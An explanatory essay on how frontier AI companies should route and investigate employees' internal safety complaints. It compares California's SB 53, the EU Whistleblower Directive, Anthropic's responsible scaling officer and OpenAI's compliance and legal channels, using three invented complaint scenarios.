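# Who should receive and investigate internal AI safety complaints

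## What an internal AI safety complaint is and what the law requires

An internal AI safety complaint is a report in which someone working at an AI company alleges to the company that it is mishandling the risks of its models. The complaint might concern a test that nobody ran, or a decision to release a model on weak evidence. In external whistleblowing, the worker goes to a regulator or another public authority instead. A company that takes internal complaints has to decide who receives them and who investigates them. This is hardest when the complaint accuses a senior person, or when it depends on technical evidence that few people in the company can assess.

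Many of these complaints refer to the company's safety framework, its published rules for testing its models and limiting severe risks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A framework typically describes dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets thresholds for deciding that a model has them, and lists the safeguards such a model needs.

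The leading developers first wrote these frameworks voluntarily. In September 2025 California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. An employee who reports a breach of the framework may therefore also be reporting a breach of California law.

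### Two kinds of complaint

A noncompliance report is a complaint that the company, or someone in it, has broken the safety framework. A safety judgement dispute is a complaint that a decision is unsafe, whether or not it breaks a rule.

Noncompliance reports and safety judgement disputes need different people to handle them. For a noncompliance report, the investigator compares what the framework requires with what people did, using test logs, approval records and interviews. A trained investigator with full access to the records can often do this with only occasional technical help. In a safety judgement dispute, both sides may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the evidence justifies the decision, so a finding that everyone followed the procedure would not resolve the complaint. Whoever handles the dispute has to understand how the tests work and what they can miss, and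 needs the standing to reopen a decision a qualified colleague has already made.

In practice, it can be hard to tell a breach of a framework from a disagreement about safety, because frameworks contain broad standards as well as precise rules. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before it deploys a model. A researcher who thinks the safeguards are inadequate could present that view as a breach of the framework, and has a reason to, because the law protects reports of breaches more widely than disagreements. The first reader of a complaint should therefore classify it by its content rather than by the label its author chose.

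Company policies also differ in what they count as a safety complaint. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reviewed OpenAI's revised policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The policy's "AI Safety Concerns" category includes violations of the Preparedness Framework, unsafe model outputs and gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Anthropic's published policy, as AIWI describes it, addresses noncompliance with the RSP. If a policy covers only noncompliance, a researcher who thinks an approved model is dangerous must identify a broken rule before the complaint qualifies.

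### Three invented complaints

Three invented complaints, all set at a large AI developer, show how much the choice of handler depends on the case.

In "the missed test", the safety framework requires an evaluation of a model's ability to help with biological weapons before the company puts the model into wide use. A team skipped the evaluation to meet a launch date. An engineer on another team notices that no results are on file and reports it. This is a noncompliance report, and the records should largely settle whether the team ran the evaluation. It is also fairly clear that the company should run the test now and restrict the model until the results are in.

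In "The disputed sign-off", a model went through every required evaluation, and the company's safety officer read the results and approved it. A researcher who worked on the tests thinks the evidence is too weak because the testers made too little effort to draw out the model's full abilities. Nobody broke a rule, so this is a safety judgement dispute. The safety officer would ordinarily know most about the question, but the researcher is challenging that officer's judgement.

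"The misled board" is the most serious of the three. An employee says that executives told the company's directors in a safety report that a safeguard had passed its tests, when internal results showed that it had failed. The investigator must find out what the tests found and what the executives knew when they wrote the report. The complaint also implicates people who could normally control an investigation, and it concerns information the board relies on to supervise them.

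### Five tasks and the qualities they need

Handling a complaint involves five tasks, which a company can give to one office or divide among several.

- The recipient is the person or body to whom the employee sends the complaint for action.
- A case manager logs it, passes it to an investigator and tracks it until someone closes it.
- The investigator establishes the facts.
- The decision-maker rules on the findings and orders any correction.
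- An overseer checks that the others are doing their work, for example by asking why a case has sat untouched for two months.

Giving all five tasks to one office is quick and means few people know about the complaint. But an early mistake or bias then goes uncorrected. If the safety officer in "the disputed sign-off" received, investigated and ruled on the complaint, the researcher would be doing little more than raising the issue with the same person again. Dividing the tasks lets people check each other's work, but it requires more handovers, and more people might work out who complained.

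The investigator needs technical knowledge most, and the decision-maker also needs it when the dispute is about a safety judgement. A case manager needs less of it, but must be able to tell an urgent complaint from a routine one. Independence means having no stake in the outcome, so it depends on the case. A safety officer may be independent enough to investigate a test that another team skipped, but not to investigate his or her own approval. Authority to correct means the power to order a new test, delay a release or withdraw a model. An outside investigator may be fully independent but lack this authority, in which case someone inside has to act on the findings.

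The recipient of a confidential complaint knows who made it and keeps the name secret, while an anonymous complainant withholds their name from everyone. Neither fully protects the complainant in a small technical team. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research organisation, warns that companies will probably be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, especially when only a limited group may use the channel. In "the disputed sign-off", the researcher might be identifiable from the argument, since perhaps three or four people know the tests well enough to make it.

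Staff must also trust the people who handle complaints, or they will not report. AIWI advise employees to check how independent the reporting function is from management and the legal department before using it. They also cite research by Kohn and colleagues which found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This gives employees a reason to be careful about whom they tell, though it does not measure the risk of reporting internally, because it leaves out everyone who did so and came to no harm.

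### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 places its main duties on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by the evaluation organisation METR, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers subject to Californian and European safety rules.

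The state's Labor Code, in a section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee can disclose information anonymously. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury. The employee must believe in good faith that the information points to either a violation of the Act's transparency chapter, which includes the duty to comply with the safety framework, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

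A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model is liable to contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

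These rules cover some of the three invented complaints more clearly than others. "The missed test" fits well, because failing to follow the framework violates the Act. The researcher in "the disputed sign-off" has no violation to report, and so must believe that the danger reaches the catastrophic threshold, which is hard to judge when the complaint is that the evidence is poor. "The misled board" is uncertain. The Act forbids a large frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, but it is arguable whether a report from executives to their own directors counts as a statement by the company. The case would be much clearer if the same falsehood appeared in a published safety report.

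It is also unclear how many people are covered employees. LawAI points out that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. The definition excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. An older section of the Labor Code also protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a superior or to a colleague with authority to investigate it. So the engineer in "the missed test" is protected from retaliation even without being a covered employee, but may have no right to use the anonymous channel. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy does not restrict which employees may use its channel for these concerns.

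After a covered employee makes a disclosure, the company must send them a monthly update on the status of the investigation and any action it has taken. Because the employee may be anonymous, the channel has to carry messages both ways. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the investigation.

The company must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once each quarter, but it need not share them with an officer or director whom a covered employee has accused of wrongdoing. In "the misled board", the company could therefore leave the accused executives out of the quarterly updates while still informing the other directors. However, the exception does not expressly ban the company from sharing the complaint with the accused person, and it does not prevent an accused executive from running the channel or choosing the investigator. A quarterly update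 could also come too late if the false report concerns a model that the company plans to release next week.

The choice of recipient may affect an employee's legal protection. For covered employees, the Act protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. An outside ombudsperson, who hears concerns in confidence and is not part of management, does not fit easily into that list. Employees need only good faith to use the internal channel, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation or a danger. LawAI note that an honest employee without reasonable cause could use the channel properly, lose anonymity and have no claim for retaliation under this section. They also put the maximum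 fine for breaching the whistleblower rules at $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a company of this size, although an employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages.

### What the EU Whistleblower Directive requires

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the EU Whistleblower Directive, is older and covers far more than AI. It requires member states to make private organisations with 50 or more workers set up internal reporting channels. Each organisation must designate an impartial person or department to follow up on reports, and the same person or department may also receive them. An outside provider may run the channel under the same safeguards. Whoever runs it must protect the identities of the reporter and anyone the report mentions.

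The organisation must acknowledge a report within seven days. Within three months of the acknowledgement, it must give the reporter feedback, which means explaining what action it has taken or plans to take, and why. A company can therefore meet the deadline while its investigation is still open. Member states decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, whereas SB 53 requires companies to accept them. The Directive does protect contractors, job applicants and former workers, although a company need only open its internal channel to its own workers.

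The Directive has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 87 Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* (2024), applies the Directive to reports of infringements. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force a few days before 2 August, postponed several other duties but did not change the general date, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). Article 87 does not appear in the list of amendments in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

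How well this works depends on national law, because the Directive takes effect mainly through each member state's own statute. All 27 had passed one by April 2026, but none yet complied fully, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). In a guide written before the August date, Koivula and Koch expected that some states might be slow to add the AI Act to their laws. They also thought it unclear whether the protection would cover risks that arise only from internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of a model it has not released. SB 53 expressly covers such risks.

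The Directive covers acts that defeat the purpose of a rule as well as acts that break it, so it leaves some room for disputes over safety judgements. But the reporter must still connect the concern to a duty in EU law, and a breach of the company's own framework may not be enough. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a model posing systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, contrary to Article 55 of the AI Act. The engineer in "the missed test" could probably make a similar connection, since the Act's rules for the most capable models include evaluation, but the researcher in "the disputed sign-off" would find it harder.

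### The office that the laws do not name

Neither law specifies which office should receive a complaint. SB 53 requires only that the internal process be "reasonable", which it does not define. LawAI warns that a company may give the channel to its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who could be the subject of a complaint, and that employees will then stay silent. SB 53 does not clearly prohibit either arrangement. It also lets the company choose the investigator, decide how much technical expertise the investigation needs, and decide whether an employee can appeal the outcome.

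The Directive goes further by requiring the designated person or department to be impartial, but whether they are impartial depends on the complaint. A safety officer could follow up on "the missed test" but would be a poor choice for "the disputed sign-off". A compliance team that reports to the chief executive could manage both but would struggle with "the misled board". A company that names a single recipient for every complaint will eventually receive one that this recipient should not handle.

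## The responsible scaling officer as recipient

At Anthropic, a report that someone has broken the Responsible Scaling Policy goes by default to the responsible scaling officer (RSO), the executive in charge of implementing the policy. The RSO knows the rules well and can act on a breach, but also approves many of the decisions that staff might complain about.

### What the RSO decides

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to appointing a responsible scaling officer (RSO) in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), in 2023, and kept the commitment in later versions. The current version appears to be 3.4, dated 8 July 2026. Under it, the RSO receives and addresses reports of noncompliance. The RSO also approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency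 with the policy, makes sure that the work has enough resources, proposes changes to the policy, and decides how to interpret it.

Much of this power comes from Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing. The company's experts draft each report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment that depends on it can go ahead. After deciding, they send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The board and the LTBT must approve a report only when Anthropic's case rests heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create.

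The RSP does not name the RSO's superior. The board has some oversight, because it approves changes to the policy and learns of the RSO's decisions on Risk Reports. But both known holders of the post have been co-founders with a second senior job. Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, held it for the first year. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) states that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024.

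Kaplan is probably still the RSO, although the latest evidence is a year old. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) named him as the RSO that December. Kaplan signed *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on 4 December, as co-founder and chief science officer and did not mention the RSO role.

Anthropic's RSO has been one of its founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for a public share offering, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. If he is right, an RSO who is a founder belongs to the group that controls the company, and the board's formal oversight may be weaker than it appears.

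### How Anthropic's routing changed

An Anthropic employee described the anonymous channel publicly in 2024, while McCandlish was RSO. A two-page policy on the company's internal network linked to a reporting platform run by an outside firm. The link also worked from outside the company, so someone could file a report from a personal device or after leaving. The reporter described the concern, attached any documents, and received a random password to log back in and exchange messages. The report went to the RSO unless the reporter chose to send it to the board.

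The same employee expected to raise most concerns openly in the company's chat channels and said colleagues sometimes did this. If that is the usual practice, the formal channel will mostly receive complaints that someone was afraid to raise openly or had already raised without success. The recipient's independence matters more for these complaints than for routine questions.

Anthropic first published its reporting policy in December 2025. According to AIWI, staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service, and the reports still went to the RSO. Outside research partners and organisations that evaluate models also seemed able to use the channel. Anthropic handled misconduct unrelated to the RSP under other, unpublished policies.

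The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic introduced a revised policy internally, which it published on 24 March. Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of RSP updates that the revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation. An informal enquiry would suit the engineer in "the missed test", who might first want to know whether the results are stored somewhere else.

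Under the revised policy, Anthropic's Integrity and Compliance team manages the cases, so someone other than the RSO now knows that a complaint exists and can ask what has happened to it. The RSO still investigates by default, with the team's help. Staff can also send a report to other leaders, and version 3.4 of the RSP requires at least one available recipient to be an executive who does not report to the RSO.

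### The case for the RSO

The argument for sending complaints to the responsible scaling officer (RSO) is that breaches of a safety framework are technical, and the RSO knows the rules and the models and can order a correction quickly.

Anthropic's own record gives some idea of how technical breaches are. In 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the RSP and found four ways in which it had fallen short, which Anthropic list in the same log. In one case, staff had finished a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, which anyone could establish from the dates once they knew how to count the interval. The other three were harder to assess:

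- Staff had replaced the tests of model autonomy named in the policy with different ones.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one domain, staff had not designed the evaluations to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

An investigator without technical training could confirm that staff had used different autonomy tests from the original ones, but would struggle to judge whether those tests were as good.

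"The missed test" is closer to the late evaluations, since a compliance officer could read the logs. The investigation would become technical only if the team replied that another evaluation had measured the same ability, because someone would then have to decide whether it had.

Changes to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* have made expertise more important. Earlier versions listed the safeguards that a model needed at each level of capability. Version 3.0 (2026) recommends that the industry make strong arguments that a model is safe, and it describes the safety goals Anthropic sets for itself as "not hard commitments". Some rules are still easy to check, such as the deadline for Risk Reports, but others depend on judgement. Under version 3.4, for example, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those it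 has already analysed. An employee who thought that Anthropic had wrongly skipped this analysis would have to challenge its view of the model's capabilities.

The RSO's knowledge is also useful in "the missed test". Someone who interprets the framework and reads the risk assessments could quickly say whether the evaluation was compulsory, whether other results made up for missing it, and which team should have run it. Other people know these things too. Specialists draft the Risk Reports, and Anthropic promises to share the unredacted versions with at least 200 employees, so an investigator from another office could ask one of them. But each person consulted may guess who complained, and an RSO who already knows the subject can consult fewer people. The RSO's expertise is a better reason to consult the RSO than to put the RSO in charge.

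The best argument for sending complaints to the RSO is speed. An RSO who learns that a biological weapons test is missing can withhold approval for any wider release until the team has run it. A compliance officer with the same information would first have to persuade the RSO or the chief executive. The chief executive shares the final decision on plans that depend on a Risk Report, and the RSP does not expressly let the RSO withdraw a released model alone. Even so, few people could act faster, and a delay could be dangerous if the model is already in wide use. But the RSO can act quickly without running the investigation. A case manager could tell the RSO on the first day that the results are missing, without saying who noticed, while someone else investigates why.

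In "the missed test", an RSO who approves deployments should have seen before the launch that the results were missing. If the team launched without approval, or falsely told the RSO that it had run the test, the RSO can investigate with little personal stake. If the RSO approved the launch and overlooked the gap, a full account of what went wrong has to include the RSO's own mistake. The case manager needs to find out which of these happened before handing over the case.

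### The objection from self-review

The RSO's duties are so broad that an RSO who investigates complaints will often be reviewing his or her own work. A complaint that a safeguard is too weak may be about a safeguard the RSO approved, and a complaint that a team had no time to test properly may be about how the RSO allocated resources. Someone can make either complaint without accusing the RSO of misconduct. Even an honest RSO who has already weighed the evidence and reached a conclusion is likely to find the same evidence convincing again.

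In "the disputed sign-off", the RSO might well reply that the approval already accounted for the limits of the testing. Anthropic's 2024 review describes a similar case. The company had noted the missing techniques in an internal report on the model's capabilities and judged the risk of substantially underestimating the model to be low. That judgement may have been correct, and Anthropic disclosed the gap publicly. But a researcher who disagreed with it would gain little from an investigation by someone who had already accepted it.

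The RSO's authority to interpret the RSP makes the problem worse. The researcher could try to report the dispute as noncompliance by citing the RSP's commitment to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk. The RSO would then have to decide how much effort is significant, after approving a model based on the effort in question.

The RSO can also work with the chief executive to propose rule changes, which the board must approve. After the late evaluations, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six because it thought rushed tests were of lower quality. That reason is plausible, but when a company responds to a breach by relaxing the rule, it helps if someone who had no part in the breach checks whether the rule was at fault.

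The RSO can still play a useful part in such disputes. If the researcher has noticed a flaw that everyone else missed, the RSO could order new tests the same day and end the dispute. Anthropic also collects internal criticism of each Risk Report before the RSO approves it, which gives the researcher an ordinary way to object. Self-review becomes a serious problem when the RSO has already heard and rejected the researcher's argument and then receives the formal complaint about it.

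### What a separate case manager and a choice of recipients can fix

A defender of Anthropic's arrangement could reply that the February 2026 policy deals with much of this. The Integrity and Compliance team has its own record of each case, so an RSO cannot let one lapse unnoticed. The researcher can send the complaint to another leader. The board also receives quarterly updates on noncompliance reports, including those that investigators did not substantiate.

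These measures work well against neglect but less well against honest mistakes. The compliance team can check that the RSO interviewed the right people and answered every point in the complaint. But if the RSO mistakenly concludes that the testing was adequate, the team probably lacks the technical knowledge to disagree. Another executive might also lack that knowledge and turn to the RSO for advice.

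The other executive may not be very independent either. Someone who does not report to the RSO may still report to the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports jointly with the RSO. If Mowshowitz is right about the founders' control, an executive who isn't a founder and sided with the researcher would also be contradicting one of the people who run the company.

Letting complainants choose a recipient also relies on them to spot the conflict of interest. The researcher in "the disputed sign-off" knows who approved the model, but the engineer in "the missed test" works on another team and may not know. Anthropic does require reports about the RSO's conduct to include a board member among their recipients, but it is unclear whether an approval given in good faith counts as "conduct". If it does not, the requirement would not cover the most common kind of conflict.

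The case manager could close part of this gap by checking, for every report, whether the RSO approved the decision in question or decided how to interpret the rule behind it. If so, the RSO would give evidence, and someone else with technical knowledge would investigate. The RSO could still handle "the missed test" if the team had bypassed the approval process, but not "the disputed sign-off".

Anthropic would also need someone who could act on a finding that the RSO was wrong. In most cases the RSP leaves the final decision on a model to the chief executive and the RSO, so an investigator who agreed with the researcher would have to persuade them to reverse it or take the matter to the board.

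### Whether other developers have a similar officer

It is unclear whether any other developer has an officer who both runs the safety framework and receives complaints about it. In December 2025, AIWI found that only two of six major AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments, so outsiders could not tell who received complaints there. Even a company with a senior safety officer could send complaints to compliance or legal staff instead.

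## Compliance and legal staff as recipients

At OpenAI, an employee can escalate a safety complaint to the compliance team. Before January 2026, the company's lawyers had a larger role. Both arrangements avoid much of the self-review problem that Anthropic's responsible scaling officer faces, because compliance staff and lawyers do not ordinarily decide whether a model is safe. But they usually know less about the models, and the lawyers have a duty to the company that may conflict with the complainant's interests.

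### Lawyers, compliance staff and internal auditors

People often lump legal, compliance and internal audit together, but the three functions do different work.

- Company lawyers advise the company on its legal position and defend it against claims, including claims by its own employees.
- Compliance staff monitor whether people in the company keep the rules. They also run reporting lines and look into suspected breaches.
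- Internal auditors test whether the company's controls work, and they report to the board. A control is a procedure for preventing or catching a failure, such as a rule that nobody can release a model until the test results are on file.

In "the missed test", a lawyer would ask whether the company had violated SB 53 and how it should respond. A compliance officer would find out who skipped the evaluation and whether that violated the framework. An internal auditor would ask why the release process let the model through, and whether it had let other models through in the same way.

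In some companies, the head of compliance reports to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. A complaint to compliance then reaches someone whose boss has a duty to defend the company.

### OpenAI's rules in 2024 and 2026

Under the policy that OpenAI (2024) published in October, employees could take a concern to a manager, human resources, any member of the legal team, or the Integrity Line, a service that accepts anonymous reports. The legal team also answered questions about the policy.

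OpenAI handled reports of misconduct differently from disagreements over decisions. "Dedicated functions", which the policy did not name, investigated reported violations of law or company rules and sent some types of report directly to the board's Audit Committee. Concerns about business or policy choices, including product launches, went to the teams responsible for those choices. So a report about the missed test could have led to an investigation, but a complaint about the disputed sign-off would probably have gone back to the people whose decision the researcher was challenging.

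OpenAI replaced this policy on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The new version appears to be still in force, since the web page introducing it had not changed by July. Compliance now manages the Integrity Line, tracks each concern and consults relevant experts. OpenAI asks staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion where they can, because resolving such concerns takes a lot of context, but staff may go to Compliance at any time.

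When Compliance receives an AI safety concern, it works with the experts to check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If not, it can escalate the concern to senior leadership, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), or the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that advises on risks under the Preparedness Framework. The policy leaves that choice to Compliance and the experts. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation".

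OpenAI does formally investigate misconduct reports, so a lot depends on how it classifies a complaint. The policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an AI safety concern, but lists violations of law and intentional violations of AI safety policies as misconduct. The complaint in "The missed test" could be either. The engineer knows only that the results are missing, and someone would have to investigate to learn whether the team skipped the test deliberately. Even an unintentional breach of the framework may be misconduct, since it may also violate SB 53. OpenAI could remove the doubt by formally investigating every noncompliance report.

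### Whom the company's lawyers represent

A company's lawyer represents the company, not its employees. The State Bar of California's *Rule 3-600 Organization as Client*, which applied until 2018, described the client as "the organization itself", and the rule that replaced it keeps the principle. According to the commentary in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules*, employees do not become the lawyer's clients, and the lawyer may not give them information about the legal work without the company's authority. Nebraska's rule, published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, requires lawyers to explain to an employee who their client is when they know, or should know, that the company's interests conflict with the employee's.

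An employee who complains to the legal department may be giving information to the lawyers who would defend the company if the employee later sued for retaliation. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025) made this criticism of OpenAI's 2024 reporting channels. AIWI quotes stronger advice from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, which tells insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially if company lawyers handle the reports. The Center notes that those lawyers have no obligation to pass a complaint to the government. This advice is sensible for someone whose main concern is legal protection, but less helpful to an engineer who wants the company to run a missing test this week, since a regulator is unlikely to act that quickly.

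The lawyer's duty to the company can also help the complainant. Under the usual American rule, a lawyer who knows that someone in the company is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury must normally report it to a higher authority, up to the board if necessary. In "the misled board", the client is the company, not its executives, so a lawyer who protected the executives at the company's expense would be failing in that duty.

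The rule is much less help to the researcher in "the disputed sign-off", where nobody broke the law. Under the Minnesota commentary, lawyers must ordinarily accept managers' decisions even when it is doubtful whether those decisions are prudent. Decisions about policy and operations, including ones "entailing serious risk", are not in themselves the lawyer's business. A lawyer could read the complaint, agree that the approval looked unwise, and still properly take no action.

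### Legal privilege

When lawyers run an investigation, the company may be able to keep much of it secret. Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer, even to a court. The leading U.S. decision on how this applies to internal investigations is the Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981).

In 1976 accountants discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid government officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel sent a questionnaire to managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and about 33 other people. After the company disclosed some of the payments, the tax authorities demanded the questionnaires and interview notes. Upjohn refused, citing attorney-client privilege. A lower court held that the privilege covered only the senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice.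 The Supreme Court disagreed, because more junior employees often have information the lawyers need. It held that the privilege protected what Upjohn's employees had told the lawyers, since they had spoken at their superiors' direction so that the company could get legal advice.

The lower court had feared that a broad privilege would create a "zone of silence" around companies. The Supreme Court answered that the privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts. The authorities could not demand to know what employees had told Upjohn's lawyers, but they could ask those employees what had happened, and they had already interviewed about 25 of them.

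A later case shows how privilege can keep an investigation from a whistleblower. Harry Barko, who had worked for the military contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, sued it in 2005, alleging that it had defrauded the US government through inflated costs and kickbacks in Iraq. He asked for the records of the company's own investigation, conducted under a code of conduct that its law department oversaw. The trial judge ordered the company to produce them because regulations and company policy, rather than a need for legal advice, had prompted the investigation. An appeals court overturned that order in 2014. The judge then ordered production on other grounds, and the appeals court overturned those orders too (Judge Wilkins, *In re Kellogg Brown & Root*, 2015).

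This suggests that a company could run the reporting process SB 53 requires through its lawyers and still withhold the results. The Act requires the company to update the employee monthly but does not expressly give the employee a right to the findings. However, the two cases applied federal law. A retaliation claim under SB 53 would rest on California law, which has its own privilege rules, so the outcome might differ.

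Privilege would probably make little difference in "the missed test", because anyone with access to the files can check whether the results are there. It could matter a great deal in "the disputed sign-off". The test results themselves would not become privileged. But if the company's lawyers asked an expert whether the testing had been thorough enough, the company might be able to withhold the expert's opinion, which is what the researcher wants to know.

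Defenders of attorney-client privilege argue that it produces better investigations because people speak more frankly in confidence. A tester might admit to a lawyer, for example, that the team had stopped testing early because of a deadline. But the privilege belongs to the company, which can waive it and give the tester's account to a prosecutor. An employee who understands this has less reason to be frank than someone talking to a personal lawyer. The Supreme Court also argued that companies would investigate less thoroughly without the privilege. This seems the stronger argument, since a company that expects its report to be used against it in a lawsuit has a reason not to write one. However, the Court supported the argument with reasoning rather than evidence.

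Lawyers are also good at preserving evidence. They can impose a legal hold, an instruction to keep every record that might be relevant to a claim. OpenAI lists breaking a legal hold as misconduct. In "the disputed sign-off", a hold could protect the prompts, the model's answers and the exact version of the model that the team tested. Without these, nobody could later check how hard the testers had tried.

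A company can get most of these benefits without putting its lawyers in charge. The lawyers could impose the hold and advise on liability while someone else establishes the facts and writes an account for the complainant. The company would give up some protection in court, and a company that expects to be sued may refuse. But if the company keeps the findings secret, the complainant cannot tell whether the investigator understood the problem.

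### Compliance staff and "the disputed sign-off"

Compliance staff are better placed than lawyers to receive most complaints. They handle reports as part of their ordinary work, so they are used to keeping records, keeping names confidential and following up with people who do not reply. They also did not approve the work themselves, so they have no decision to defend. In "the missed test", compliance staff with a little technical help may be all the company needs.

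A compliance officer could also help in "the disputed sign-off" by recording the researcher's argument, asking the safety officer to answer each point in writing, and checking whether the safety officer knew about the criticism before approving the model. But the compliance officer, like Anthropic's compliance team, would probably lack the technical knowledge to judge the answers.

OpenAI's test of "sufficient information" has this problem. Compliance could apply it narrowly and find that the safety officer had read all the results. Or it could ask whether those results were good enough to justify the approval, which is what the researcher disputes. Compliance would need an expert to answer that, and the expert might work for the safety officer or have helped to design the tests. AIWI could not tell whether OpenAI's experts come from inside or outside the company. OpenAI commits to checking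 for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, but not before it chooses experts to review a safety concern. It should check these experts too, since those who best understand a test have often run it themselves.

Escalation may not solve the problem either. If the SAG had already advised in favour of the release, sending it the complaint would mean asking the same people again. Senior leadership may have made the decision to release. Of the bodies OpenAI names, the SSC is the most likely to be independent of the approval, but the researcher cannot insist that Compliance send the complaint there.

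Compliance staff also depend on executives for their budgets and careers. A compliance officer who thinks the researcher is right may have to say so to the people who want to launch the model, without the power to delay the launch. The pressure would be weaker if the head of compliance reported to a board committee and executives needed the committee's consent to dismiss that person. OpenAI's policy does not specify whom Compliance reports to. Its EU appendix designates Compliance as the "impartial function" that the Whistleblower Directive requires, but the designation alone does not protect the team from pressure.

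### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's policies

AIWI assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU Directive. They also used data from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index to compare the policy with reported practice. Whistleblowing specialists contributed to the analysis and reviewed it, including Wim Vandekerckhove, who convened the group behind the international standard on the subject. AIWI identified seven priority issues that they thought would deter well-informed employees from reporting safety concerns internally:

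- The legal team controlled the process, despite its duty to the company.
- There was no evidence of independent governance or board-level accountability for the system.
- OpenAI did not publish any measures of how well the system worked.
- Employees had no assurance of hearing back after a report.
- It was unclear whether employees could legally enforce the promised protections.
- The policy did not make clear who would receive a report or what would trigger an independent investigation.
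- OpenAI did not explain who could learn a reporter's identity.

AIWI then made a preliminary assessment of the 2026 policy and found that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed 8 of their 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 they considered critical. They welcomed the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety concerns and the new deadlines for replying to employees. The count of eight does not show how many recommendations OpenAI had addressed only in part. AIWI may not have caused the changes, since OpenAI told them it had begun its revision before receiving their findings.

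AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance was of the legal department, human resources and senior executives. It found no assurance that OpenAI would refrain from using privilege against an employee in a retaliation case, and no way for an employee to appeal or go directly to the SSC. AIWI based these doubts mainly on the policy's text and acknowledged that OpenAI may have unpublished safeguards. It also warned against concluding that OpenAI's system is weaker than those of its competitors, most of which had published no policy.

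Confidentiality may have weakened in one respect. In 2024 OpenAI prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The main text of the 2026 policy does not repeat that ban. It instead gives a technical assurance that OpenAI cannot use the line's metadata to work out who made a report. This would not protect someone whose colleagues recognised them from the argument in their report.

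### What internal audit would add

Internal audit could reduce the dependence on executives, because auditors report to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares options for what auditors should examine, who should employ them, how often they should work and what information they should have access to. It draws on professional auditing standards, research on AI governance and examples from other industries. The paper did not test the design at a developer, so its ratings of benefits and drawbacks are informed judgements.

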